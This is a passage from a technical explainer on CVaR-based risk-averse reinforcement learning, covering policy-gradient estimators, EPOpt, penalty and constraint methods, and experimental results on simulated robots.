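The formula follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's function by holding t at VaR, but the proof by Tamar and colleagues shows more clearly why VaR is subtracted. The tail must keep a total probability of α as θ changes, so any probability added inside it is balanced by an equal amount leaving across its edge. Every run at the edge has a loss equal to VaR, so this crossing changes the tail's total probability-weighted loss by VaR times the probability that moved. Collecting the terms replaces L with L − v.

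Ordinary policy gradients also subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the loss to reduce variance. The choice of constant doesn't affect their expected gradient, because S averages to zero over all runs. S generally doesn't average to zero over the tail alone, since the policy may take some actions more often in runs that end badly. The constant therefore affects the direction of the CVaR update, and subtracting VaR gives the correct direction.

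An example from Tamar and colleagues, restated here for losses, shows how large the error can be. Suppose the loss is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the policy controls its mean m, and α = 0.5. Raising m by 1 raises CVaR by 1, so the true gradient is 1. Without a baseline, the estimate averages about 1 + 0.8m, which is 9 when m = 10 and has the wrong sign when m = −2, where it is −0.6.

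### One update with ten seeds

Suppose the hopper picks long or short strides at the start of each run, and θ is a single number that sets the probability of long strides to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, p is 0.5, and S is 0.5 for a run with long strides and −0.5 for a run with short ones. A batch of ten seeds produces these losses, in metres left on the 20-metre course:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
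|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | long | short | long | short | short | long | long | short | long | short |
| Loss | 1 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

At α = 0.2 the tail holds seeds 3 and 7, with losses of 11 and 7, so CVaR is 9. The worst loss outside the tail is 6, on seed 5, and this is the sample's VaR under the quantile definition. The estimated gradient is

$$\frac{1}{0.2\times 10}\big[(11-6)\times 0.5+(7-6)\times 0.5\big]=1.5 .$$

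The gradient is positive, so making long strides more likely would raise CVaR. A descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ from 0 to −0.15 and lowers the probability of long strides from 0.5 to about 0.46.

Training on the average loss would move θ the other way. Long strides lose 4 metres on average in this batch and short strides lose 5. With the batch mean of 4.5 as the baseline, the gradient of the average loss is −0.25, so the same step size raises the probability of long strides slightly, to 0.506.

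Without a baseline, the same batch gives a CVaR gradient estimate of (11 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.5)/2 = 4.5, which has the right sign but is three times as large as the estimate with VaR subtracted. If the team instead defines L as minus the distance covered, every loss falls by 20 metres. The tail losses become −9 and −13, and the estimate without a baseline becomes −5.5. The update would then make long strides more likely, although nothing about the hopper has changed. Subtracting VaR prevents this because VaR also falls by 20 metres, so the estimate stays at 1.5.

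Subtracting the average tail loss, 9, also gives a wrong gradient estimate. The two tail runs get weights of 2 and −2, which cancel because both runs used long strides, so the estimate is zero. This baseline keeps only the differences between tail runs and discards what they have in common.

### Bias from a finite batch

The true VaR is unknown during training, so the algorithm estimates it from the same runs that it then weights, which biases the gradient estimate. The bias is easiest to see in the CVaR estimate itself. The algorithm chooses the threshold t that minimizes this estimate on the batch, so the estimate is too low on average. Suppose each simulated run of policy A has a 10% chance of a fall, and α = 0.1. A batch of ten runs contains no fall about 35% of the time, and the estimate is then 1. Otherwise it is 11, so the average is about 7.5, well below the true CVaR of 11.

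The bias shrinks as the number of runs N grows. Tamar and colleagues proved that it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N for the likelihood-ratio gradient, and Hong and Liu proved that it shrinks faster than 1/√N for the pathwise gradient.

The choice of threshold matters when the tail holds only a few runs. The algorithm of Tamar and colleagues sets t to the smallest loss in the tail, so that run gets a weight of zero. In the ten-seed example, t is 7 and only seed 3 contributes, which lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 1. With this threshold, if losses are normally distributed and the policy controls their mean, a tail of k runs gives on average (k − 1)/k of the true gradient, or half with two tail runs and 98% with 50. Setting t to the worst loss outside the tail removes the bias in this normal case. For other distributions, it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected average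 loss of the k worst runs in a batch, which can differ from the gradient of the true CVaR.

Tamar and colleagues also proved that repeated updates converge to a local optimum of CVaR if the steps shrink and the batches slowly grow. For example, a step size of 1/i and a batch size of (log i)⁴ at update i are enough. The proof assumes continuous losses. For whole-number scores, they suggest adding a little random noise, although their Tetris experiment worked without it.

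That experiment used α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, so each tail contained 50 games. Clearing one line scored 1 point and clearing four at once scored 16, which rewarded players for waiting to clear four together. The CVaR player and an ordinary policy-gradient player started from the same partly trained policy. The CVaR player ended with a lower average score than the ordinary player but a higher average over its worst games. It had learned to avoid deep wells, which are narrow gaps that score well when a piece fills them but make the stack dangerously high.

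### EPOpt as a complete loop

*EPOpt* applied the idea to neural network policies for simulated robots. Its hopper had four random parameters: torso mass, ground friction, damping in the foot joint, and joint inertia. The simulator drew each from a bell curve with its ends cut off. Torso mass, for instance, had a mean of 6, a standard deviation of 1.5, and limits of 3 and 9. Each training iteration has four steps:

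1. Draw 240 simulators from the perturbation distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode of up to 1,000 steps in each.
3. Rank the 240 runs by return and keep the worst share α. At α = 0.1 that is 24 runs.
4. Update the policy on those runs and discard the rest.

The update in step 4 can use any standard policy gradient method. *EPOpt* used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy's action probabilities. In a comparison at α = 1, TRPO did much better than REINFORCE, the classic method, which has no such limit.

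In the experiments that compared tail levels, training lasted 200 iterations, or 48,000 episodes. The first 100 iterations used α = 1, which includes every episode in the update, and the last 100 used the chosen α. Starting with a small α made learning unstable. An untrained hopper falls almost everywhere, and an update that mostly penalises bad episodes can limit the exploration needed to find good ones. A small α also wastes samples, since at α = 0.1 the last 100 iterations use only 2,400 of their 24,000 episodes.

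*EPOpt* used a baseline that estimates the expected return at each time step, fitted to the tail runs only. It tested the baseline's importance by training with it for 100 iterations at α = 1, then switching to α = 0.1 and either keeping or removing it. Without the baseline, performance dropped very quickly. The hopper's returns are mostly positive, so its losses are negative, and leaving out the baseline makes every tail run's actions more likely, as in the example with distance covered. Removing the baseline also makes updates noisier, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

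### Ranking simulators and ranking runs

*EPOpt* optimises a slightly different objective from the one it states. The stated objective ranks simulators by the policy's expected return in each and maximises the average over the worst share. The algorithm runs each simulator once and ranks the individual runs, so a run with an unlucky start in an easy simulator can be counted among the worst. A follow-up, *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019), therefore describes the algorithm as only approximately sampling from the worst simulators.

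The two rankings can select different training data. In the earlier example, perturbation X always produces a loss of 4, and perturbation Y produces a loss of 0 or 10 with equal chance. At α = 0.5, training on the stated objective uses all of Y's runs, good and bad. Ranking single runs instead selects Y's bad runs and half of X's.

The choice of ranking also determines which baseline is correct. If the algorithm selects simulators by their true expected return, the selection doesn't depend on the policy's actions in any one run, so S averages to zero within each selected simulator and any constant baseline gives the right expected gradient. If the algorithm selects single runs, VaR is the only constant baseline that does. A baseline fitted to the tail therefore suits the stated objective, which ranks simulators, better than it suits the algorithm, which ranks single runs.

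On the hopper, the mismatch probably did little harm. For the final policy at α = 0.1, the 10th percentile of returns within each simulator was close to the mean, so returns depended much more on a simulator's physics than on chance within it. Both rankings then select nearly the same runs. However, that test varied only the starting conditions within a simulator, while training runs also include the policy's random actions.

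*Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) gives a gradient estimator for the CVaR objective. The estimator uses repeated runs to estimate the average loss and its gradient under each sampled parameter setting, then averages the gradients over the worst settings. The paper proves that the estimate converges to the true gradient.

### The hopper results

*EPOpt* compared eight tail levels on a grid of hopper parameters. Each column of the table is one policy, and the last is the one TRPO trained on a single simulator with average parameters. All figures describe returns, so higher is better except for standard deviation.

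| Training α | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Single simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2889 | 3063 | 3097 | 3121 | 3126 | 3122 | 3133 | 3224 | 1710 |
| Standard deviation | 502 | 579 | 665 | 706 | 869 | 1009 | 952 | 1060 | 1140 |
| 5th percentile | 1662 | 1618 | 1527 | 1461 | 1013 | 984 | 1005 | 1198 | 352 |
| 10th percentile | 2633 | 2848 | 1833 | 1635 | 1241 | 1196 | 1516 | 1354 | 414 |
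| 25th percentile | 2841 | 3223 | 3259 | 3251 | 3114 | 1969 | 2187 | 1928 | 646 |
| 50th percentile | 2939 | 3286 | 3362 | 3395 | 3412 | 3430 | 3363 | 3461 | 1323 |
| 75th percentile | 2966 | 3336 | 3423 | 3477 | 3504 | 3481 | 3486 | 3557 | 3088 |
| 90th percentile | 3083 | 3396 | 3483 | 3513 | 3546 | 3567 | 3548 | 3604 | 3272 |

Most of the gain in average return came from varying the simulator. Moving from one simulator to many, with α = 1, raised the mean from 1710 to 3224 and the 10th percentile from 414 to 1354. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 then reduced the mean by 5%, to 3063, but more than doubled the 10th percentile, to 2848. The 5th percentile rose much less, from 1198 to 1618.

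A return of about 2,500 roughly corresponds to a hopper that stays upright for the whole episode. At α = 1, the 25th percentile is below that mark and the median is above it, so the hopper fell in between a quarter and half of the tests. At α = 0.1, it fell in between 5% and 10% of them, so training on the tail prevented most of the falls.

Lowering α further, to 0.05, brought almost no benefit. The mean fell to 2889 and the 10th percentile to 2633, while the 5th percentile rose by only 44 points. Each update at this setting used just 12 runs, which may explain part of the declines.

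At α = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.75, the 5th percentile was lower than at α = 1, so a moderate focus on the tail seems to have made the worst cases worse. The table gives no spread across training seeds, so a difference of a few hundred points between neighbouring levels could come from one lucky or unlucky training run. The 10th percentile differs much more between α = 1 and α = 0.1, and it rises steadily as α falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

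These figures also don't measure CVaR directly, because a percentile, like VaR, doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are. The tests used a grid, which gives extreme parameter combinations more weight than the bell-shaped distributions used in training. The results are good evidence that tail training made falls rarer on this hopper, but they don't show how much it improved the average over the worst tenth of the training distribution.

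### Masses that training never varied

*EPOpt* also tested a policy on variation that was missing from its training. Every training simulator had a torso mass of 6, while friction, damping and inertia varied as before. The policy, trained at α = 0.1, still performed well over a broad range of torso masses, although the range was narrower than for a policy trained on varied masses.

The guarantee from the dual form doesn't extend to these masses. A gait that copes with low friction or stiff joints may also cope with a heavier body, which would explain the result. The comparison policy trained on a single simulator, and the experiment didn't include training with varied friction, damping and inertia at α = 1. The results therefore show that varied training generalised to a new parameter, but not that CVaR was responsible.

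When the real conditions are far from the training distribution, *EPOpt* can also correct the distribution. It runs the policy on the target system, estimates which simulator parameters best fit the recorded motion, shifts the distribution towards them, and trains again. In one test, the target hopper's mass and friction were very unlikely under the initial distribution. *EPOpt* needed five episodes on the target to find a policy that stayed upright and eleven to find a good one. TRPO starting from scratch on the target would have needed more than 20,000 episodes.

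### Later comparisons

*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) later found a less favourable trade-off when it reran *EPOpt* at four tail levels on a half-cheetah and on a simpler point-mass task. Scores fell on both tasks as α shrank. One half-cheetah score dropped from 2718 at α = 1 to 1478 at α = 0.25, while one point-mass score fell much less, from 36.3 to 34.3. A small loss in average return on the hopper therefore doesn't mean the loss will be small on another robot.

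Hiraoka and colleagues compared their method with a version of *EPOpt* at α = 0.1 on three simulated robots, each with two kinds of perturbation distribution, and averaged the results over 36 training seeds. Their method, which minimises the average loss while keeping CVaR under a limit, achieved a better average return than the *EPOpt* version in every case. It also achieved a better CVaR, even though the *EPOpt* version optimised only CVaR. An exact optimiser of CVaR could not have done worse on that measure, so the *EPOpt* version probably did worse because it learned from a small, noisy set of tail runs, not because of the objective itself.

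## Adding the tail as a penalty or a constraint

A CVaR-only objective ignores everything outside the tail. At α = 0.2, a hopper that stops 3 metres short on all ten seeds has the same CVaR as one that does so on two and finishes the course on the other eight. Training on the tail alone also discards most of each batch, which may be why Hiraoka and colleagues did better with a CVaR limit. Many methods therefore keep the average in the objective and add the tail to it.

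### Three objectives

Training can minimise CVaR, minimise the average plus a multiple of CVaR, or minimise the average while keeping CVaR under a limit:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L),\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[L]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L),\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[L]\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\le d .$$

The number λ is the penalty weight, and d is the limit, which safety researchers call the cost budget. At α = 0.2, policy A from the earlier example has a mean loss of 2 and a CVaR of 6, while policy B has a mean loss and a CVaR of 3. Minimising CVaR alone selects B. With a penalty, A scores 2 + 6λ and B scores 3 + 3λ, so B is better when λ exceeds 1/3. With a limit of 4, only B is allowed. With a limit of 6 or more, both are allowed, and A is selected because its mean loss is lower. With a limit of 2, neither is allowed.

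The penalty form uses every run. With a differentiable simulator, a run outside the tail has weight 1 in the gradient, and a run inside it has weight 1 + λ/α. At α = 0.2 and λ = 1/3, a tail run counts about 2.7 times as much as a run outside the tail.

A limit d is usually easier to justify than a weight λ, because d is in the same units as the loss. But a limit may be impossible to meet, and it provides no incentive to make the tail better than required. Choosing λ is even harder when the average and the tail measure different things. In safety research, the average is usually taken over the task return, and the tail over a separate cost, such as the number of steps spent in a hazard. The weight then sets how much return to give up for a given reduction in the tail of the cost, so it depends on the scale of both.

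### Learning the penalty weight

Designers rarely know in advance which λ will produce a given CVaR, so most constrained methods adjust it during training. They replace the constrained problem with its Lagrangian,

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_\theta\ \ \mathbb{E}[L]+\lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)-d\big),$$

and repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record their losses or costs.
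2. Estimate CVaR from the worst share α.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(CVaR − d)), where η is a step size. This raises λ if CVaR is over the limit and lowers it if CVaR is under.
4. Update the policy to reduce the average loss plus λ times CVaR.

The weight λ can oscillate. Suppose training can only choose between A and B, the limit is 4, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. A is over the limit by 2, so λ rises to 0.2 and then to 0.4. That is above 1/3, so training switches to B. B is under the limit by 1, so λ falls to 0.3 and training switches back to A. λ then cycles through 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and every third policy is A. The CVaR values average 4 over a cycle, but training may stop on A, which breaks the limit. Choosing at random between A and B in those proportions also breaks the limit, with a CVaR of about 4.3, because A's falls are concentrated in the tail.

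Real policies change gradually, but they have a similar delay. λ keeps growing while costs are over the limit, so by the time costs fall, λ may be larger than necessary. A smaller η reduces the swings but leaves the policy over the limit for longer.

If no available policy meets the limit, λ keeps rising. With a limit of 2, even B exceeds it by 1 at every update. The average loss eventually has almost no influence, and a real policy may stop doing the task. Tetteh and Fleming saw a collapse of this kind in one run on the simulated ant with a self-adjusting λ. The return reached 2,715 during training, but the final policy's return was −628. Its CVaR of cost was 6.1, well within the budget of 25, so it would have passed a check on safety alone.

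The weight λ also has to suit the scale of the rewards. In the same study, robot walking and running tasks had rewards in the thousands and needed a fixed λ of 20 to 30. Navigation tasks had rewards in the tens and used a λ of 0.06 to 0.15, so a weight copied from one group to the other would be off by a factor of more than 100.

### Limits on cost and limits on return

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) develops this approach for tail risk, minimising the expected value of one cost subject to a limit on the CVaR of a second. An alternative version limits the probability that the second cost reaches a threshold. This chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on VaR and suits tasks with a clear failure, such as a collision.

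The CVaR version uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and treats the threshold t as a third unknown. Each round adjusts t and the policy's weights to lower the Lagrangian, and adjusts λ to raise it. Chow and colleagues proved that these updates converge to a locally optimal policy if they run at suitably different speeds and some policy strictly satisfies the limit. They tested the algorithms on deciding when to stop a process and on personalised advertising, where the CVaR-constrained algorithms kept worst-case revenue above the company's yearly target.

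*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea to neural network policies for simulated robots. Its method, CVaR Proximal Policy Optimization (CPPO), maximises the average return while constraining the CVaR of that same return, with no separate safety cost. When the robot's physics change, the drop in average return is at most proportional to the size of the change times the gap in value between the policy's best and worst states. The constraint is meant to narrow that gap by raising the value of the worst states.

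CPPO's limit moves during training, because any fixed limit would become too easy to meet as the policy improved. The algorithm sets the limit to the average of the worst runs in the previous round, using a larger share of runs than the constraint does. For example, the worst 10% of runs might have to do as well on average as the worst 20% did a round earlier. A policy that stays the same can't beat this limit, because its worst 10% is never better than its worst 20%. The constraint therefore keeps pushing the policy to improve but doesn't enforce any particular level of safety.

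Ying and colleagues trained ten policies per method on each of five simulated robots. The table gives average returns for CPPO, ordinary PPO, and a neural network version of Chow and Ghavamzadeh's earlier CVaR-constrained method.

| Robot | PPO | CPPO | Earlier CVaR method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3372 | 3515 | 7 |
| Half-cheetah | 3245 | 3681 | 929 |
| Walker | 2946 | 3194 | 597 |
| Swimmer | 122 | 183 | 55 |
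| Hopper | 2726 | 3145 | 1039 |

CPPO had the highest average on every robot. On the hopper, the standard deviation across training seeds also fell from 886 to 158. The gains on the ant, half-cheetah and walker were smaller than the standard deviation across seeds, so they are only weak evidence that CPPO is better on those robots. The earlier CVaR method did far worse than PPO. Ying and colleagues attribute this to its weaker policy updates, so the optimiser mattered much more than the tail constraint.

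They then changed the robots' masses and added noise to their observations, neither of which had varied in training. CPPO's advantage was clearest on the swimmer and the hopper. The earlier CVaR method's return was low to begin with, so the fact that it changed little is weak evidence of robustness. All of these tests measured average return, so they don't show how much CPPO improved the tail.

### Estimating the tail from each state

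Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) limits the CVaR of a separate safety cost. It adds a "safety critic" to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. The safety critic is a network that predicts the distribution of future cost after a given action in a given state. WCSAC uses the CVaR of this distribution to check whether the policy meets the constraint and to adjust the penalty weight.

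The original version models future cost as a normal distribution, which gives a simple formula for CVaR. At α = 0.1, CVaR is the predicted mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. In a 2023 follow-up, Yang, Simão and colleagues warned that this approximation can underestimate cost. They also tested a version that learns the quantiles directly, which behaved more cautiously and performed very well in complex environments.

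In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) tested how well a bell curve predicts limit violations for two simulated robots whose costs rarely exceeded the limit. Given the actual mean and standard deviation, the bell curve underestimated the frequency of violations by a factor of about 30,000 on one task and two million on the other.

Other researchers have had mixed results with WCSAC. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) used it as a baseline on a navigation task at α = 0.9 because that setting had given the best reward and cost. This setting is almost risk-neutral, since it averages nearly all outcomes. Tetteh and Fleming ran the bell-curve version at α = 0.1 with a fixed λ of 5. On the ant it stayed within the cost budget but had a return of −683, and on the hopper its CVaR was 180 against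 a budget of 25. The fixed λ may partly explain these results, since the original method adapts it.

WCSAC uses its critic's CVaR both to penalise risky actions and to set λ. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) keeps the critic's CVaR for the penalty but sets λ from the costs of recently completed episodes, so λ can still rise if the critic underestimates the tail early in training.

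Suppose the last ten episodes had costs of 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the budget is 25. The mean is 21, so an update based on the mean lowers λ. At α = 0.5, the setting used in the experiments, CVaR is 40, so an update based on CVaR raises λ. Keswani and colleagues prove that the CVaR signal is never smaller than the mean signal, since the average cost of the worst episodes can't be lower than the average cost of all episodes. A CVaR limit therefore affects λ much like a stricter limit on the mean.

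The method was compared with five others on ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, with five training seeds each. It had the lowest or joint lowest average cost on seven tasks, and on four of the six walking, running and swimming tasks it also had the highest return. On the navigation task PointGoal1, its average cost was 16.9, compared with 20.0 for SAC under a mean-cost limit, but its return was 11.0, compared with 15.0 for SAC.

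These are all average costs, so they leave the tail largely unknown. If costs can't be negative, CVaR can be as large as the mean divided by α, so an average of 16.9 is compatible with a CVaR of 169 at α = 0.1. The method also trains several reward critics with added noise, so the comparison with other algorithms doesn't isolate the effect of the tail term. A separate test that varied only α is more informative. Smaller values lowered the average cost with little loss of return, while α = 1 often left the average cost near or above the budget.

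### How few runs inform the constraint

Tangri and Calliess analysed why tail constraints are hard to enforce at strict levels. They compared three ways to estimate from N runs whether a policy keeps the probability of exceeding a cost limit below a small α.

- Counting violations uses only the runs that exceed the limit. If the violation probability is p, that is about pN runs.
- A CVaR constraint uses only the runs beyond VaR, or about αN.
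- A constraint on the mean and variance uses every run with a non-zero cost.

The variance of each gradient estimate, relative to the squared size of the true gradient, is inversely proportional to the number of informative runs. With 500 runs, α = 0.02 and a violation probability of 1%, counting violations gives about five informative runs and CVaR gives ten. The mean and variance use all 500 if every run has a nonzero cost.

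Their own method, Canary, uses the mean and variance through Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a variable exceeds its mean by a given amount. For a limit ℓ, a mean cost μ and a standard deviation σ, the method requires

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\alpha}-1}\ \le\ \ell .$$

The left side is the largest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and standard deviation can have. At α = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. For a normal distribution, a constraint on CVaR itself would require only about 2.4. Canary's constraint is therefore much stricter, though its estimate is steadier.

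Tangri and Calliess tested it with 30 training seeds on an ant with a limited battery, a robot navigating around hazards, and a small frozen lake with icy tiles. The target was a violation probability of at most 2%. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) here counted violations, and CVaR-CPO is a version of CPO with a CVaR constraint. Each cell gives the violation probability and then the average reward, both from the second half of training.

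| Method | Ant | Navigation | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4%, 1321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.00 |
| CPO, counting violations | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, 48 | 4.5%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |

Keeping CVaR under a limit guarantees that at most a share α of runs exceed that limit. On the ant task, every CVaR-CPO policy exceeded the limit in more than 2% of runs, so these policies missed both the 2% target and their CVaR constraint. Canary met the target on every ant seed and on 87% of seeds in the other two tasks, navigation and the lake. CVaR-CPO also met it on 87% of navigation seeds, with a higher reward than Canary, but on only 53% of lake seeds.

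Tangri and Calliess searched over settings only for CPPO, so its results weren't due to a lack of tuning. On the lake, all 12 settings left the violation probability between 32% and 37%, even with λ at its maximum. On the ant, responding more strongly to violations lowered the probability to about twice the target, but going further made training unstable and caused the reward to collapse.

Canary's statistical advantage depends on most runs having some cost, as they do when the cost is battery use. If at most a fraction α of runs have nonzero cost, the mean and variance come from the same few runs as CVaR.

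### Navigation tasks where no constraint worked

In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming published a direct test of whether training can bring tail cost within budget while the policy still performs its task. The CVaR budget was 25, at α = 0.1. Earlier researchers had mostly reported average cost, even when their methods constrained the tail.

They began with five standard algorithms that limit average cost: CPO, the related method FOCOPS, and Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC. The tasks were PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, where a robot drives to goals among hazards, and PointButton1, where it presses buttons. They tested all five algorithms on PointGoal1 and two on each of the other tasks, with one to four training runs per combination. CVaR ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Average cost, an easier standard to meet, also exceeded the budget in eight of the nine combinations.

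Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1.

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) predicts whether the robot can still avoid violations. In one version, the policy pursues reward where it can and minimises predicted violations everywhere else.
- Budget as state (4 runs) lets the policy observe how much of its cost budget remains and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is spent.
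- A tail-driven Lagrangian (12 runs) sets λ from the costs of the ten latest episodes, using CVaR or the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- A quantile critic (9 runs) predicts the distribution of future cost for each state and action and penalises its upper tail, much as Safe Langevin SAC does.

None of the methods worked. On PointGoal1, return approached zero as the constraints tightened, while CVaR stayed above roughly 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, return was near zero at every setting, with CVaR between 200 and 420. The methods that used λ kept a high return only when λ was close to zero, and their average cost was then far over budget.

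A robot that abandons the task can still be unsafe, because cost accumulates at every step spent in a hazard. If the robot stalls in one, its total cost can be very high by the end of a 1,000-step episode. Violations built up over long stretches in the worst navigation episodes plotted by Tetteh and Fleming. They suggest that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, which would make it hard for any penalty to discourage violations without also discouraging the task, but their experiments don't establish that this is the cause.

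Each of the 38 runs used a single training seed, and only 17 PointGoal1 policies, one of them unconstrained, had the full set of test measurements. The agreement across such different methods is still strong evidence that adding CVaR to the objective is not sufficient. Tangri and Calliess's results on their own version of PointGoal1 support the same conclusion. Their limit was four times as high, at 100, and two methods met the 2% target on most seeds, but the reward for both was less than a tenth of the unconstrained reward.

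### Locomotion tasks that didn't need a tail term

Results differed for robots that had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Each step over the limit incurred a cost of 1, and the budget was again 25. Tetteh and Fleming's controller, OQ-SAC ("optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC"), predicts 16 quantiles of future cost and penalises the average of the top four, so its training tail level is 0.25. While collecting data, it shifts each action slightly towards those that might combine high reward with low cost, to stop the penalty from suppressing exploration. The penalty weight is fixed for each task.

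They also trained a variant that penalises average predicted cost instead of the tail, with the same weight, to find out which parts mattered. Each cell gives the average return, then the CVaR of cost at α = 0.1.

| Robot | OQ-SAC | Average-cost variant | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2868, 0 | 2948, 0 | 3255, 597 |
| Hopper | 877, 1.0 | 1246, 0.5 | 1164, 97 |
| Ant | 2656, 0.9 | not tested | 2909, 6.1 |
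| Walker | 1617, 10.7 | not tested | 1273, 6.8 |

OQ-SAC met the limit on every training seed for the half-cheetah, hopper and ant. On the walker it met the limit on four of five seeds, and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. The average-cost variant also met the limit on every seed of the two tasks it was tested on. Its return on the hopper was higher than OQ-SAC's, although the returns varied widely between seeds. The half-cheetah returns aren't comparable, because OQ-SAC trained for half as long. A variant that kept the CVaR penalty but removed the exploratory shift was also safe on both robots.

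Simply lowering the budget on average cost also worked in some cases. With a training budget of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian reduced the half-cheetah's CVaR to 0 with a return of 1693. With a budget of 5, it did the same for the hopper with a return of 1000. PPO-Lagrangian reached a safe tail on the hopper at a budget of 5, with a return of 1319, but not on the half-cheetah at any budget tried. Each test used one training seed.

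So a tail term wasn't necessary on these two tasks. Since CVaR can't exceed the average cost divided by α, any policy with an average cost of 2.5 or less has a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1. OQ-SAC's average costs on the four robots were between 0 and 2.4. When a policy can almost eliminate cost and still do its task, penalising the average heavily enough also controls the tail.

A tail term can help more when some cost is unavoidable but the policy can either spread it evenly across episodes or concentrate it in a few. The study has no clear example of this. OQ-SAC failed on all four navigation tasks in the main comparison, with CVaR between 204 and 468 and returns below 5. On a box-pushing task, its average cost of 20 was within budget, but its CVaR was 204.

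### How often an episode is both safe and successful

Tetteh and Fleming propose that training can control the tail when a policy reliably produces safe, high-return episodes. In 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of half-cheetah episodes and 99.5% of walker episodes, and the safe episodes had median returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of all episodes were both safe and successful.

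Part of this explanation follows from the definition of CVaR. If 10% or more of episodes exceed the budget, then so does every episode in the worst tenth, and their average must exceed it too. More than 90% of episodes therefore have to be within budget. Even that isn't enough if the remaining few are very costly, as happened when Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR of cost |
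|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

CVaR rose with the number of hazards, except at two, while the return held steady until there were sixteen. But each row is one policy from one training seed, and none of the five policies met the limit. The experiment therefore does not show how many hazards make the tail uncontrollable.

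The larger comparison can't identify the cause either. The tasks with a controllable tail all involved locomotion, and the rest all involved navigation. The two groups differ in what the robot observes, how it moves and how costs arise, so any of these could explain the result. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge this confounding and describe their explanation as an association, not a necessary or sufficient condition.

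The explanation is also hard to use as a forecast, because the share of safe, successful episodes is measured on policies that have already been trained. A low share could mean that the task doesn't allow more of them or that training failed to find a better policy. An engineer could tell which by looking for any controller, even a hand-written one, that is safe and successful on nearly every seed. If one exists, the limit is achievable and the problem is the training method.

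## Learning when few runs fall in the tail

A small α leaves a CVaR policy gradient with little data. At α = 0.05, *EPOpt* learned from only 12 of the 240 runs in each update. If tail runs vary about as much as other runs, an average over 12 is roughly 4.5 times as noisy as an average over 240. Offsetting the extra noise would take 20 times as many episodes. Two other problems remain no matter how many episodes the designer runs.

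### Ignored successes and identical failures

Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call one of these problems "blindness to success". They demonstrate it in a maze with a short path and a long path to a goal. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 in total. In 20% of runs, a guard watches the short path and imposes a random penalty that averages 32 points. The short path has the better average return, but the long path has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

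They trained a policy in this maze with the likelihood-ratio gradient of Tamar and colleagues, using 400 runs per update. At times, up to half the runs in a batch took the long path. None of those runs was ever among the worst 20, so the policy never learned from them.

The other problem is a vanishing gradient. The update weights each tail run by L − t, the amount by which its loss exceeds VaR. If more than a fraction α of runs tie for the worst loss, VaR equals that loss and every weight is zero. The policy then doesn't change, so the next batch is likely to have the same ties. In the maze, as many as 90% of runs tied. In most updates, none of the worst 20 runs had reached the guard or the goal, and each had lost exactly 32 points.

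A larger batch doesn't help. Suppose a share β of runs tie for the worst loss, with β greater than α. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within n updates of N runs each is at most

$$n\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{N(\beta-\alpha)^2}{2\beta(1-\beta)}\Big).$$

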